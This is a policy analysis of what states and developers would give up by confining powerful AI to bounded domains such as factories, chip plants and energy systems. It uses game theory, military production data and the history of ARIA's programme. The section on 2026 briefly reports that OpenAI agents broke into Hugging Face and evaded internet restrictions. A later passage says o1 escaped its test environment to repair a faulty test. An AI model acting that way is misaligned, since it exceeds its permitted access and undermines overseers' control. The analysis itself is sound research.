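Scholars of international relations distinguish absolute gains, or how much better off a state becomes, from relative gains, or how much it improves compared with others. A simple formula combines them:

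strategic value = own gain − r × rival's gain

A state that cares only about its own gain has r = 0, and one that cares only about the gap between its gain and its rival's has r = 1. At r = 0.9, a gain of 50 units for both states is worth 5 to each, while a gain of 10 for one state alone is worth 10 to it. A state that cares mostly about the gap can therefore value a small lead more than a large shared gain.

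Suppose that unrestricted AI would bring each of two rivals 10 units, and AI in bounded domains only 4.

| Who restricts AI | Own gain in wealth | Strategic value at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 10 | 1 |
| Both states | 4 | 0.4 |
| This state alone | 4 | −5 |

If both states restrict AI, each gives up 6 units of wealth but only 0.6 units of strategic value. A state that restricts itself alone gives up the same wealth and ends up 5 units worse off than if neither had AI. The strategic loss therefore depends on what the rival does as well as on the bounded share.

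The size of r depends on the danger a state faces. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a game-theoretic model to argue that states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face, rather than because they prefer being ahead. In his model, a state worries about a rival's gain when the rival could use it to attack successfully, and worries much less when the losses from war would outweigh the benefits of starting one. Nuclear weapons should therefore lower r between the great powers, unless AI threatens to make them useless.

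The number of rivals also matters. Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less among many. Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the problem, and a later exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) did not settle the question. The two-state case seems closer to the present because the United States and China are so far ahead in AI.

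In battle, a small lead in numbers can have a disproportionate effect. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1916 that when every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a force's strength equals the quality of its units times the square of their number. If 1,100 drones fight 1,000 equally good ones under this rule, about 460 of the larger fleet remain when the smaller is destroyed. Doubling the number of drones quadruples the fleet's strength, so targeting software would have to make each drone four times as effective to match that. Real battles fit the rule only loosely, but it shows why governments care so much about production.

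### Sorting the military and security uses

The verdicts in the table are judgements based on the middle definition of bounded work.

| Use of AI | Bounded? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Making weapons and drones | Yes, in closed plants | Engineers can specify every part, but scattered workshops are hard to audit |
| Chip fabrication | Yes | The plant is closed and full of sensors |
| Energy supply | Yes, for dispatch and plant control | Engineers know the physics, but new power lines also need permits |
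| Missile defence | Partly | Missiles obey known physics, but the attacker chooses the decoys |
| Verified software for critical systems | Yes | A proof checker can compare the code with its specification |
| Intelligence analysis | No | Rivals hide facts and plant false ones |
| Planning and command | No | An opponent tries to break the plan's assumptions |
| Influence operations | No | Nobody has an agreed model of why people change their minds |
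| Offensive cyber operations | No | The attacker doesn't control the target, and damage can spread |
| Diplomacy | No | Success depends on what other governments want and believe |

A closed drone plant passes the test even though its products kill people, because the test covers what the AI does in the plant, not how soldiers use the drones. The inspectors in Dalrymple's mask example could just as well confirm that a drone factory makes only the approved drone. A domain restriction might therefore reduce the risk of losing control of AI while leaving governments free to build up their arsenals.

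Missile defence is a borderline case of a bounded domain because the system has to recognise what it is shooting at. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Hitting friendly aircraft was a foreseeable hazard. Soldiers supervised the batteries but had very little time to question the system.

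Verified software offers a defence against hacking that fits inside a bounded domain. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, engineers used verification methods to rebuild the software of an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers who already had access to one part of its computer could not reach the flight controls. The main obstacle has been the labour required, since proving the core of one such system, fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. If AI finds the proofs, a state under a domain restriction could protect far more of its systems, although proofs can't prevent an employee from giving away a password.

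### Missiles and drones

The war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026 showed how quickly a rich country can run short of manufactured goods. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, estimated that American stocks of Patriot and THAAD missiles, which intercept ballistic missiles, fell from almost 2,800 to about 1,100 in five months. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026) reports this estimate and puts pre-war output at about 620 Patriots and 96 THAADs a year. At that rate, rebuilding the stocks would take more than two years, even if American forces fired no missiles and allies received none.

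Money has not quickly solved the shortage of missile interceptors. *US scrambles to rebuild missile interceptor stockpile* (World Israel News, 2026) reports that the army gave Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.62 billion in July, partly to triple the company's capacity to make Patriots by the end of 2030. Lockheed plans to expand the workforce at its Arkansas plant from about 1,200 to 1,850. If the plant's output also triples, each missile will need roughly half as much labour, so a shortage of workers is probably not the main obstacle. An opinion article, *War With Iran Has Left Western World Exposed to Ballistic Missiles* (The Maritime Executive), puts the production time for a single Patriot at 42 months. Better control of closed plants could shorten some of that wait, but governments also have to place orders years before a war.

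Cheap weapons add to the pressure. The New Republic's *Trump's Iran War Somehow Makes Missile Shortage Even Worse* puts the cost of an Iranian attack drone at roughly $20,000 and a Patriot missile at $3–4 million, and cites a Reuters report that Iran can make about 10,000 drones a month. At that rate, Iran could make as many drones in two days as Lockheed made Patriots in 2025. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controlling AI weapons, argues that an AI system matters strategically if it lets one side destroy the other's forces at a fraction of the cost of defending or replacing them. By that standard, a small model that guides a cheap drone could matter more than a much larger general model.

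More efficient factories would not close this gap. If AI cut the cost of a $3.5 million Patriot by 40%, the missile would still cost about 100 times as much as the drone. Ukraine has made more progress by using interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. These can't replace Patriots against ballistic missiles, but they show that much of the strategic gain comes from design. A sealed AI could do part of that design work if engineers specified the speed, range and price they wanted.

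Ukraine also shows how far drone production can grow during a war. In July 2026, President Zelensky said the country made 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). That is a wartime leader's claim, but procurement figures also show rapid growth. In October, the defence ministry said deliveries were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025 (Kyiv Independent, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

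Much drone production happens outside the kind of plant that a domain restriction favours. In Fakti.bg's *Expert forecasts how many Russian attack drones will target Ukraine in 2027*, the Ukrainian aviation expert Valeriy Romanenko says that Russian drones with camera links to their pilots come from scattered sites and warehouses, where workers add propellers and warheads to delivered parts. He recommends attacking the manufacturers directly. A few large sealed plants would be easier to inspect but also easier for an enemy to find and bomb, and a government at war might refuse to move production into them for that reason alone.

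### Chips and energy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that national power will come to depend on how capable a country's AI is and how many AI chips it has. The world relies on Taiwan for the most advanced of these chips, so a Chinese invasion of the island would damage the West's ability to build and use AI much more than China's. The paper warns that this could reverse the West's lead. It estimates that China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the United States set aside in the entire CHIPS Act.

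China also wants to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the finest chip patterns. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that China's project to do so, which Reuters reported at the end of 2025, had ruined the case for a joint slowdown whether or not it succeeded, because China's leaders had reason to believe it would. Running a chip plant is bounded work, but inventing a new lithography machine is open-ended research, so restricting AI to bounded domains would help a country that already has the machines more than one that still has to invent them.

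A chip plant is bounded, but the AI systems that make its chips so valuable mostly do open-ended work, so it is easy to count too much of the plant's value as bounded. If every country kept powerful AI inside factories and laboratories, the world would need fewer chips, and control of Taiwan's plants would be worth less. If only one country restricted itself, its chip plants would keep their value, because it could still export chips and use the supply to put pressure on customers.

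Energy has a similar double role. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that strategic advantage may come to depend less on scarce experts and more on abundant computing power and energy. If a team of scientists has a one-in-five chance of solving a problem with each $1 million attempt, a solution costs $5 million on average. An AI agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts at $100 each would cost $100,000 per solution. A country with more power stations and chips could make more attempts. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

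### Cyber operations and influence campaigns

Official tests show that AI has become much better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the models it tested could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from around a tenth in early 2024. Newer models are stronger. Most such tests use practice systems that no one is actively defending, so they measure skill, not the harm an attacker could do to a prepared country.

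Cyberattacks can cause great harm that is hard to confine. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which the United States and Britain attributed to the Russian military, entered companies through Ukrainian accounting software and then spread around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. That is about the cost of the Patriot and THAAD interceptors that American forces fired in the war with Iran, which was up to roughly $9 billion by The Maritime Executive's figures. A more capable attacker might disable power or communications as a war began.

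There is stronger evidence that influence campaigns can persuade individuals than that they can change the course of events. In a 2024 study, Josh Goldstein and colleagues gave Americans propaganda articles from foreign campaigns. About 24% of people who had not read an article agreed with its main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read a version written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The conversational systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested are probably more persuasive. But the researchers gave people the articles to read, whereas a government has to find an audience. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that none of five covert campaigns using its models seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result.

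Public evidence on AI in intelligence analysis, planning and diplomacy is scarce, partly because governments keep successes secret. A supervised system could still sort satellite pictures or draft plans under the autonomy limit, and an analyst who checks ten flagged images instead of searching 10,000 would save nearly all of the search time. The limit is a much greater disadvantage when decisions take seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that fast systems could reduce human control to clicking "accept, accept, accept". They suggest that human approval matters less for minor engagements than for severe or escalatory attacks. A strict autonomy limit would not exempt minor engagements, and an army that kept to it might lose to a faster opponent.

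### Wide diffusion or first invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains more than the one that invents it. Such technologies, like electricity, can be used in nearly every industry. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), he says that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that adopted these technologies across their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. One of his main cases is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemicals but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through its factories and became the leading economy.

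If Ding is right, a permanent capability limit on all powerful AI would do great harm. Under the middle definition, bounded work makes up only 10.5% of the American economy, so the limit would keep powerful AI out of almost nine-tenths of it. The autonomy limit would do much less harm, since supervised assistants could still spread through offices, schools and hospitals. A ten-year restriction might do even less harm, because general-purpose technologies have usually taken decades to raise productivity. But Ding's evidence comes from a few industrial revolutions, and AI has reached a billion people far faster than electricity did.

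The same restriction would also affect rivals unequally. With a 40% saving in the middle case, bounded AI adds 4.2% to American GDP but 7.6% to China's, because manufacturing is a much larger share of China's economy. The two gains are roughly equal in dollars because China's economy is about 60% the size of America's. The United States would give up the most in software and services, where its companies lead, and keep AI in factories, where China is stronger. An American government concerned with relative gains could therefore refuse the restriction even if it applied equally to both countries.

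Ding's view is also partly encouraging for restricted states. The Wire China reports that he thinks the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies. If operators of power grids and chemical plants adopt AI faster once a gatekeeper makes it trustworthy, a restricted country could use more AI in these industries than an unrestricted rival.

### A single decisive capability

The opposing view is that one breakthrough could make this industrial strength irrelevant. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that a lead of only months could be enough if AI improves itself quickly.

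Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. Subnuclear dominance would let a state defeat others without threatening their nuclear deterrent, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would remove the deterrent too, for example by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by stopping every missile in flight. They describe both as possibilities and add that even if a superintelligence designed a missile defence, the country's existing industry might limit how fast it could be built.

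Others doubt that such a breakthrough would be decisive. Patell and Guest stress that a state would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these weapons even if a superintelligence designed them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same authors, adds that slow progress in robotics would delay the manufacture of new weapons, and that rivals could steal the AI. Dalrymple expects the leading countries to be closely matched. A state that struck first with a supposed wonder weapon might then end up in a war of attrition like the First World War, in which production would matter again.

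A decisive advantage could also come from bounded domains. If two countries follow the same growth path and one is ahead by a fixed time, the leader's output is larger by a factor of

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

At 3% annual growth, a country with a one-year lead produces 3% more than its rival. If robots building robot factories doubled output every year, as in Binder's model, the leader would produce twice as much, and by Lanchester's rule it could field a force four times as strong. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a country at the frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. A state that allowed AI only in bounded domains might still win this race if people could do the open-ended part of building factories fast enough.

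Even a small chance that a rival finds a decisive capability can account for most of the expected strategic loss from restriction. Suppose a state restricted to bounded AI keeps 60% of an ordinary military gain worth 10 units, and so loses 4. If there is also a 2% chance that an unrestricted rival finds a capability that would make the restricted state lose another 500 units, the expected loss rises by 10, to 14. The 2% is invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real figure. Much of the disagreement about restriction is about this probability and the opposite risk, that the unrestricted state loses control of its own AI.

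Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that AGI might produce wonder weapons, shift the balance of power, help non-experts make dangerous weapons, act as an independent agent beyond human control, or provoke conflict as states race to build it. The first two are reasons for a state not to restrict itself alone. The danger of uncontrolled agents is a reason for the autonomy limit. That limit would do little about non-experts, because they can misuse a supervised assistant. Only a capability limit or strict control of access would address that. Mitre also says, in agreement with Ding, that adopting a technology has mattered more in military history than achieving the breakthrough first.

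Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. They instead propose deterrence through sabotage, in which each state threatens to disable any rival project that might bring a strategic monopoly. The options range from quietly corrupting a model's training to bombing a data centre. This would let a state restrict its own AI without accepting a rival's dominance, since missiles it already owns could destroy the rival's computers. But the state would need good intelligence about the rival's projects, and most intelligence work is open-ended. Dalrymple says a country could hide a data centre under a mountain, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that building underground takes three to five times as long and leaves the site open to sabotage during construction.

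Restricting its AI to bounded domains could even make a state safer if its rivals could verify the restriction. Patell and Guest warn that a rival might attack first if it feared that American AI would soon threaten its survival, and they look for commitments that would make such a threat impossible to carry out. Inspectors could more easily confirm what a sealed factory makes than what a general model might do. But factory inspections would not reveal whether the same government was training an unrestricted model elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead.

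## Whether developers and governments would choose the restriction

The objection also predicts that developers and governments will refuse a domain restriction because of the value it gives up. An actor that considers only its own gains and losses would restrict itself if

(1 − s)V < pL

A developer or government does better by restricting its AI to bounded domains when (1 − s)V < pL. V is the value it would get from unrestricted AI and s is the share of that value available in bounded domains, so (1 − s)V is the value it gives up by restricting. L is the loss it would bear itself in a catastrophe, and p is how much its own decision to go ahead with unrestricted AI adds to the chance of one. The condition comes from comparing the expected result of going ahead, V − pL, with the result of restricting, sV.

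Suppose V is 100 units. A developer can lose no more than the company is worth, since bankruptcy cancels the rest of what it owes, so its L might be 1,000. The loss to society might be 100,000. The smallest p at which restriction is worthwhile is the value given up divided by L.

| Loss counted | Threshold if s = 0.1 | Threshold if s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own, 1,000 | 9% | 4% |
| The whole society's, 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.04% |

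Raising the bounded share from 0.1 to 0.6 cuts the threshold by a little over half, while counting everyone's loss cuts it a hundredfold. A regulator would also count the benefit to users. If that made V ten times larger, society's thresholds would be 0.9% and 0.4%, a tenth of the developer's 9% and 4%. With a bounded share of 0.6, a developer that added 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe would go ahead, and the regulator would want to stop it. Governments can impose the restriction themselves, or they can narrow this gap by making developers liable for more of the damage, though no insurer could cover the worst outcomes.

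The developer's p is small partly because other developers contribute to the same danger. Suppose five companies together create a 5% chance of catastrophe, in equal parts. If one dropped out, the risk would fall by only one percentage point, which is too little to justify restriction at either share in the table. If all five dropped out, each would avoid the full 5%, and at a share of 0.6 each would be better off.

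### What rivals change

A company that restricts itself alone also loses customers to its rivals. If D is that extra loss, the condition becomes (1 − s)V + D < pL. Suppose two equal rivals could each get 100 units from unrestricted AI and would each lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Bounded domains hold 90% of the value, and each unrestricted rival adds two percentage points to the risk. If only one rival restricts itself, it loses 50 units to the other. The table shows the expected result for one rival.

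| | The other restricts | The other goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts | 90 | 20 |
| Goes ahead | 130 | 60 |

Each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so both go ahead and get 60, although each would have had 90 if both had restricted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A bounded share of 90% doesn't prevent it, and in this example even 100% wouldn't. In a real market D would probably shrink as the bounded share grew, because customers would have less reason to leave. Between states D could stay large, since a government concerned with relative gains may fear one open-ended capability, such as cyberattack, more than it values everything its factories make.

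In this example, the bounded share must exceed 60% for a joint restriction to be worth making. At 30%, the restriction would give each rival 30 units, half of what each gets if both go ahead, so neither would want a deal even with perfect enforcement. Whether an agreement would then last depends on D and on how well each side can check the other.

Dalrymple describes the real situation similarly. He told The Cognitive Revolution that slowing down is now a "dominated strategy" for many of the players, and that some would prefer racing to everyone slowing down. He thinks coordination would be easy if everyone knew the danger was 50% or more, and knew that everyone else knew it. In the example, both rivals would restrict without an agreement once each added more than 6 percentage points to the risk.

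But the perceived danger has fallen. Dalrymple's own estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe fell from above 70% in 2022 to under 5% in 2026, mainly because he thinks developers have become better at training systems to behave well. Each government therefore has less to fear from its own AI than from a rival that secretly breaks the deal. Dalrymple says a large accident, as opposed to misuse, could reverse this, but he thinks one is unlikely.

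### The safety tax and the pull towards agents

A safety tax is what a developer gives up in money, time or performance by choosing the safer of two systems. For a domain restriction, the tax is the lost open-ended value plus the cost of world models, proofs and monitors. Hubinger points out that a developer that built nothing would avoid all danger from its own systems but leave the risk from everyone else's unchanged. Similarly, a company that confined its AI to factories would leave the risk from its rivals' general agents largely unchanged.

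*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern first published in 2016, makes the best-known argument that the restriction sacrifices too much. A tool AI only gives information or advice, such as a map application's suggested route, and a person decides what to do, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern argues that people will prefer agents because a person in the process eventually becomes its slowest part. If human checks take up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can at most double the program's speed.

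Gwern uses chess to illustrate how the human contribution shrinks. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly chose between the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

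Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think will learn more from the same resources than one that passively receives examples. An agent can also always act as a tool by only answering questions, so given enough experience to learn when action doesn't help, it should do at least as well as a tool on every task.

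*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an article on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers are making AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense, and that engineers can't simply decide to build a docile tool. For example, OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test.

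These arguments are stronger against some versions of the restriction than others. A domain restriction allows agents inside factories and power systems, so speed is lost only in open-ended work, where the autonomy limit would require human approval. Containment could permit many of the choices that make agents better learners, because those choices take place inside a computer or a closed laboratory. Chess also has a fixed goal, whereas a lawyer reviewing a draft contract decides what the client needs as well as checking for errors. People may therefore remain useful longest in the work that is hardest to specify.

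The growth of Claude Code suggests that the market favours agents. But in Demirer and colleagues' study of software developers, unattended agents did not visibly increase releases beyond the level reached with supervised tools. Companies seem to be paying for autonomy before it has added much to their finished products, perhaps because they expect it to later or fear falling behind.

Gwern concedes that laws, fear of rare disasters and the danger of a whole fleet failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the commercial pressure would remain. The replies to Gwern suggest that a law restricting AI to bounded domains may have to resist less of that pressure than it first appears.

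### Replies to the case for general agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a world with superhuman AI but no need for a general agent. Research produces a growing range of AI services, each built for a task, including the task of developing new services. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. A city that wants a bridge could buy the design, the structural checks and the construction schedule from separate systems, which would give it general capability without handing the whole project to one agent. One section of the report is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value".

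Drexler answers the argument from speed by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. Speed favours direct control by AI in guiding a missile or trading shares. But deciding whether to buy a competitor takes a company months, so its directors can spend a day choosing between options prepared by AI without losing anything important. Competition therefore gives them little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. He applies similar reasoning to AI research, where he thinks people can guide and monitor the work from outside the fast central loop.

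A general agent may still be worth a great deal to its owner, who could tell it to make as much money as possible and then leave it alone. No single service offers that. Some of the money would come from other people, as with the AI sales agents that win customers from a rival shop, so the agent could be worth more to its owner than to the economy.

Drexler's services also go far beyond bounded domains. He argues that a system can focus on one task without a formal specification, and his example of a safe service is translation, which has no single correct result. His reply therefore supports narrow systems in the wide sense but gives little reason for a rule that requires proofs. He also expects that AI services could help people build dangerous agents and empower bad actors.

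In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of a longer essay, the physicist Anthony Aguirre draws the line elsewhere, banning only systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable at once. A bidding program for auctions has only autonomy, and the Go-playing system AlphaGo is capable but narrow. Systems with two of the three properties would need much more care but would remain legal. Aguirre argues that the permitted systems would still be powerful enough that "we may lose surprisingly little". According to a separate summary of the essay on Keep The Future Human, they would support an enormous industry.

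Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without superintelligence and calls this a real loss. He argues that people who wait can still build more powerful systems once they can make them safe, while people who rush may lose everything. But about 60 million people die every year, and a benefit that arrives ten years late doesn't reach those who die in the meantime. Waiting also preserves the option only if nobody else goes ahead. Aguirre doesn't estimate the loss. He would also allow general systems of roughly human ability, so "surprisingly little" doesn't describe what would be lost under a rule that keeps all powerful AI inside bounded domains.

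He also tells governments that weapons and command systems need AI that commanders can rely on, and that current AI isn't trustworthy enough. He proposes that the United States replace a race for AGI with a programme on the scale of Apollo to build controllable systems and rewrite existing software in provably secure form. A government persuaded by this would see unreliability as a military drawback of unrestricted AI, so it would expect to lose less by restricting it.

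Supporters of Bounded AI, the proposal to keep each system's capabilities below a dangerous threshold, accept that the leading developers aren't interested in systems made safe by their limits. But they think the industry might no longer race to AGI by default if somebody showed that bounded systems could earn almost as much in the short term. One critic replied that if people were sensible enough to stop there, they would already be slowing down, because the risks already outweigh the benefits. The critic also expected progress to continue until many more developers could build a dangerous system. Even a very profitable bounded industry would then need a law to stop the last few companies from going further.

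### ARIA's attempt to change the calculation

Dalrymple's £59 million programme at ARIA is the closest thing to a practical test of whether safe AI in bounded domains could win over industry and governments. Dalrymple's 2024 call for proposals aimed to rebut the view that AI with safety guarantees would add nothing to the economic gains from ordinary AI. First, about ten teams would study what operators needed and write test problems by hand. In a second phase, ARIA would give two to four full-time teams more than £8 million to turn the best ideas into products. The programme also had a political aim, since showing real economic gains under mathematical guarantees might build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

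The first large cut was to the £18 million grant for machine-learning tools, which had a deadline of 1 October (ARIA 2025). In an interview published that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said it had become more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial development would soon supply most of the abilities the grant was meant to create.

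In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the applications work, though the first-phase projects could finish. According to Dalrymple's programme page, the original aim was to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that carried much less risk than a general-purpose chat service. The programme had considered that developers might not make the most dangerous systems openly available, but ARIA now considers that hypothesis false. Once customers can buy a powerful general model directly, a safeguarded version has to compete with it on price, performance or trust.

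Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, revised his thesis for the programme in May 2026. She describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before and makes society's resilience to AI the new priority. The £18 million has gone into tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs.

In 2024 the programme expected a suitable area to produce billions of pounds of value in total, and in 2026 it expected hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Both estimates could describe the same project, because a benefit of £300 million a year that continued indefinitely would be worth about £5.6 billion today at the 5.33% discount rate Dalrymple used elsewhere.

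ARIA's decisions are weak evidence about whether guaranteed AI would be profitable, because ARIA cancelled the phase most likely to show this. One first-phase team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is now testing products with industrial partners, which suggests interest but doesn't show that the products would be profitable. The decisions are better evidence about political choice. The people most committed to gatekeepers stopped expecting the world to agree on them in time, and they cited the speed of general AI and the behaviour of other countries, not a lack of value in bounded domains.

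The replacement work is still bounded. By December 2026, Dalrymple's former programme was accepting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will try to break each system. Awards are £2.5–3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*. The British government, through ARIA, is therefore paying for verified systems as a defence in a world with unrestricted AI. Any country can do this without asking its rivals to restrict anything.

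### What developers and governments did in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI twice paused work after incidents involving its own agents. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. After another agent got around its internet restrictions in September, the company paused more work on its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

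These were real sacrifices for a company short of its revenue targets, and they fit the payoff condition. OpenAI would have suffered much of the harm from another attack by its own agents, so the L in its calculation was large and easy to see. But its training pause in August lasted only weeks, far shorter than a permanent restriction, and the company kept selling its other general models for every kind of work.

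OpenAI also limited what customers could do with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed in its highest category of cyber risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. This rule restricts access by how much OpenAI trusts the user, whereas a domain restriction depends on the type of work. OpenAI probably loses little business from the rule, because most customers never need to attack a computer.

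Promises to stop have become weaker. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is almost exactly the condition containing D, since a company with a long lead loses few customers by waiting.

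In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to coordinate the pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. OpenAI also asked for mandatory national rules. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to ask for such rules. But the statements required little of them, and rules can also protect established companies from new competitors.

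Governments mostly chose non-binding measures. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel to China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. The channel could eventually help governments verify a restriction, but neither government agreed to limit what its own AI may do.

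Dalrymple expects the two countries could agree on a narrower deal against misuse. They would stop releasing their strongest models for anyone to download and offer them only through services that block dangerous requests, or only to approved organisations. He thinks this is feasible because both sides could keep competing economically and militarily. A domain restriction would require them to give up some of that competition, and nothing either government did in 2026 suggests it was ready to.

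### Technologies that countries gave up or confined

Governments have refused valuable technologies before. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010, but decided after the Fukushima accident to close its plants and shut the last one in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimated the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from the power plants that replaced the nuclear ones. Voters accepted this cost because they feared an accident, and Germany could import electricity. No rival could have used its own reactors to defeat Germany, so D was close to zero.

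A ban on supersonic airliners over land is closer in form to a domain restriction. The United States imposed one in 1973 because of the noise, but Concorde could still fly supersonically over the ocean. President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. The ban was easy to enforce because people on the ground can hear a sonic boom, and it cost the United States little because Concorde was British and French. A restriction on AI would be much harder to enforce, and it would cost the United States far more because its companies lead the industry.

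Geneticists tried something like containment in the 1970s. In 1974 leading scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The following year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed to resume most of the work in sealed laboratories and to use bacteria unlikely to survive outside them for the riskier experiments. Regulators relaxed the rules as the dangers came to look smaller, and the first medicine made by this method, human insulin, reached patients in 1982. Containment sacrificed very little of the field's early value because almost all of it lay inside laboratories, whereas most of AI's early value has come from outside such boundaries.

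The history of biological weapons supports the objection more directly. The United States gave them up unilaterally in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union then signed the 1972 treaty banning them, which did not provide for inspections, and secretly ran a programme with tens of thousands of workers. A state that depended on AI as much as it now depends on nuclear weapons would consider this history before trusting a rival to keep an agreement to restrict AI.

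Civil aviation is the best precedent for an autonomy limit. Airliners could land themselves by the late 1960s, yet regulators still require two pilots on large passenger flights. The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that flying without pilots could save airlines about $35 billion a year. Airlines accept the lost savings partly because the rule also binds their competitors and partly because many passengers would refuse to board a plane without pilots.

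### Bounded autonomy with supervised general use

The pilots' rule suggests a mixed policy, in which regulators certify the bounded sites where AI may act alone and the autonomy limit applies everywhere else. In the American case from the cost-saving sum, the bounded share was 19%, but supervision raised the share of AI's value that people could keep to about 60%. That makes the policy much cheaper than confinement, but it may also remove less of the danger. If k is the share of value kept and f is the fraction of the added risk removed, restriction pays when

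(1 − k)V < fpL

Suppose a developer would get a value V of 100 without restrictions but faces a loss L of 1,000 with probability p. A strict limit that removes all the risk but keeps only 19% of the value is worthwhile when p is above 8.1%. A mixed policy that keeps 60% of the value and removes half the risk is worthwhile when p is above 8%. The mixed policy's threshold falls to 4.4% if supervision removes 90% of the risk. If supervision removes only 20%, because people approve whatever appears on the screen, the threshold rises to 20% and the strict limit becomes easier to justify.

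A regulator might prefer the strict limit where a developer prefers the mixed policy. If V is 1,000 and L is 100,000 for society, and the added risk is 1%, unrestricted AI has no net value. The strict limit is worth 190, and the mixed policy is worth 100 if supervision removes half the risk. The mixed policy is better only if supervision removes more than 59% of the risk. These numbers assume that a government could enforce the strict limit, which would mean preventing anyone from building the general models that most offices now use.

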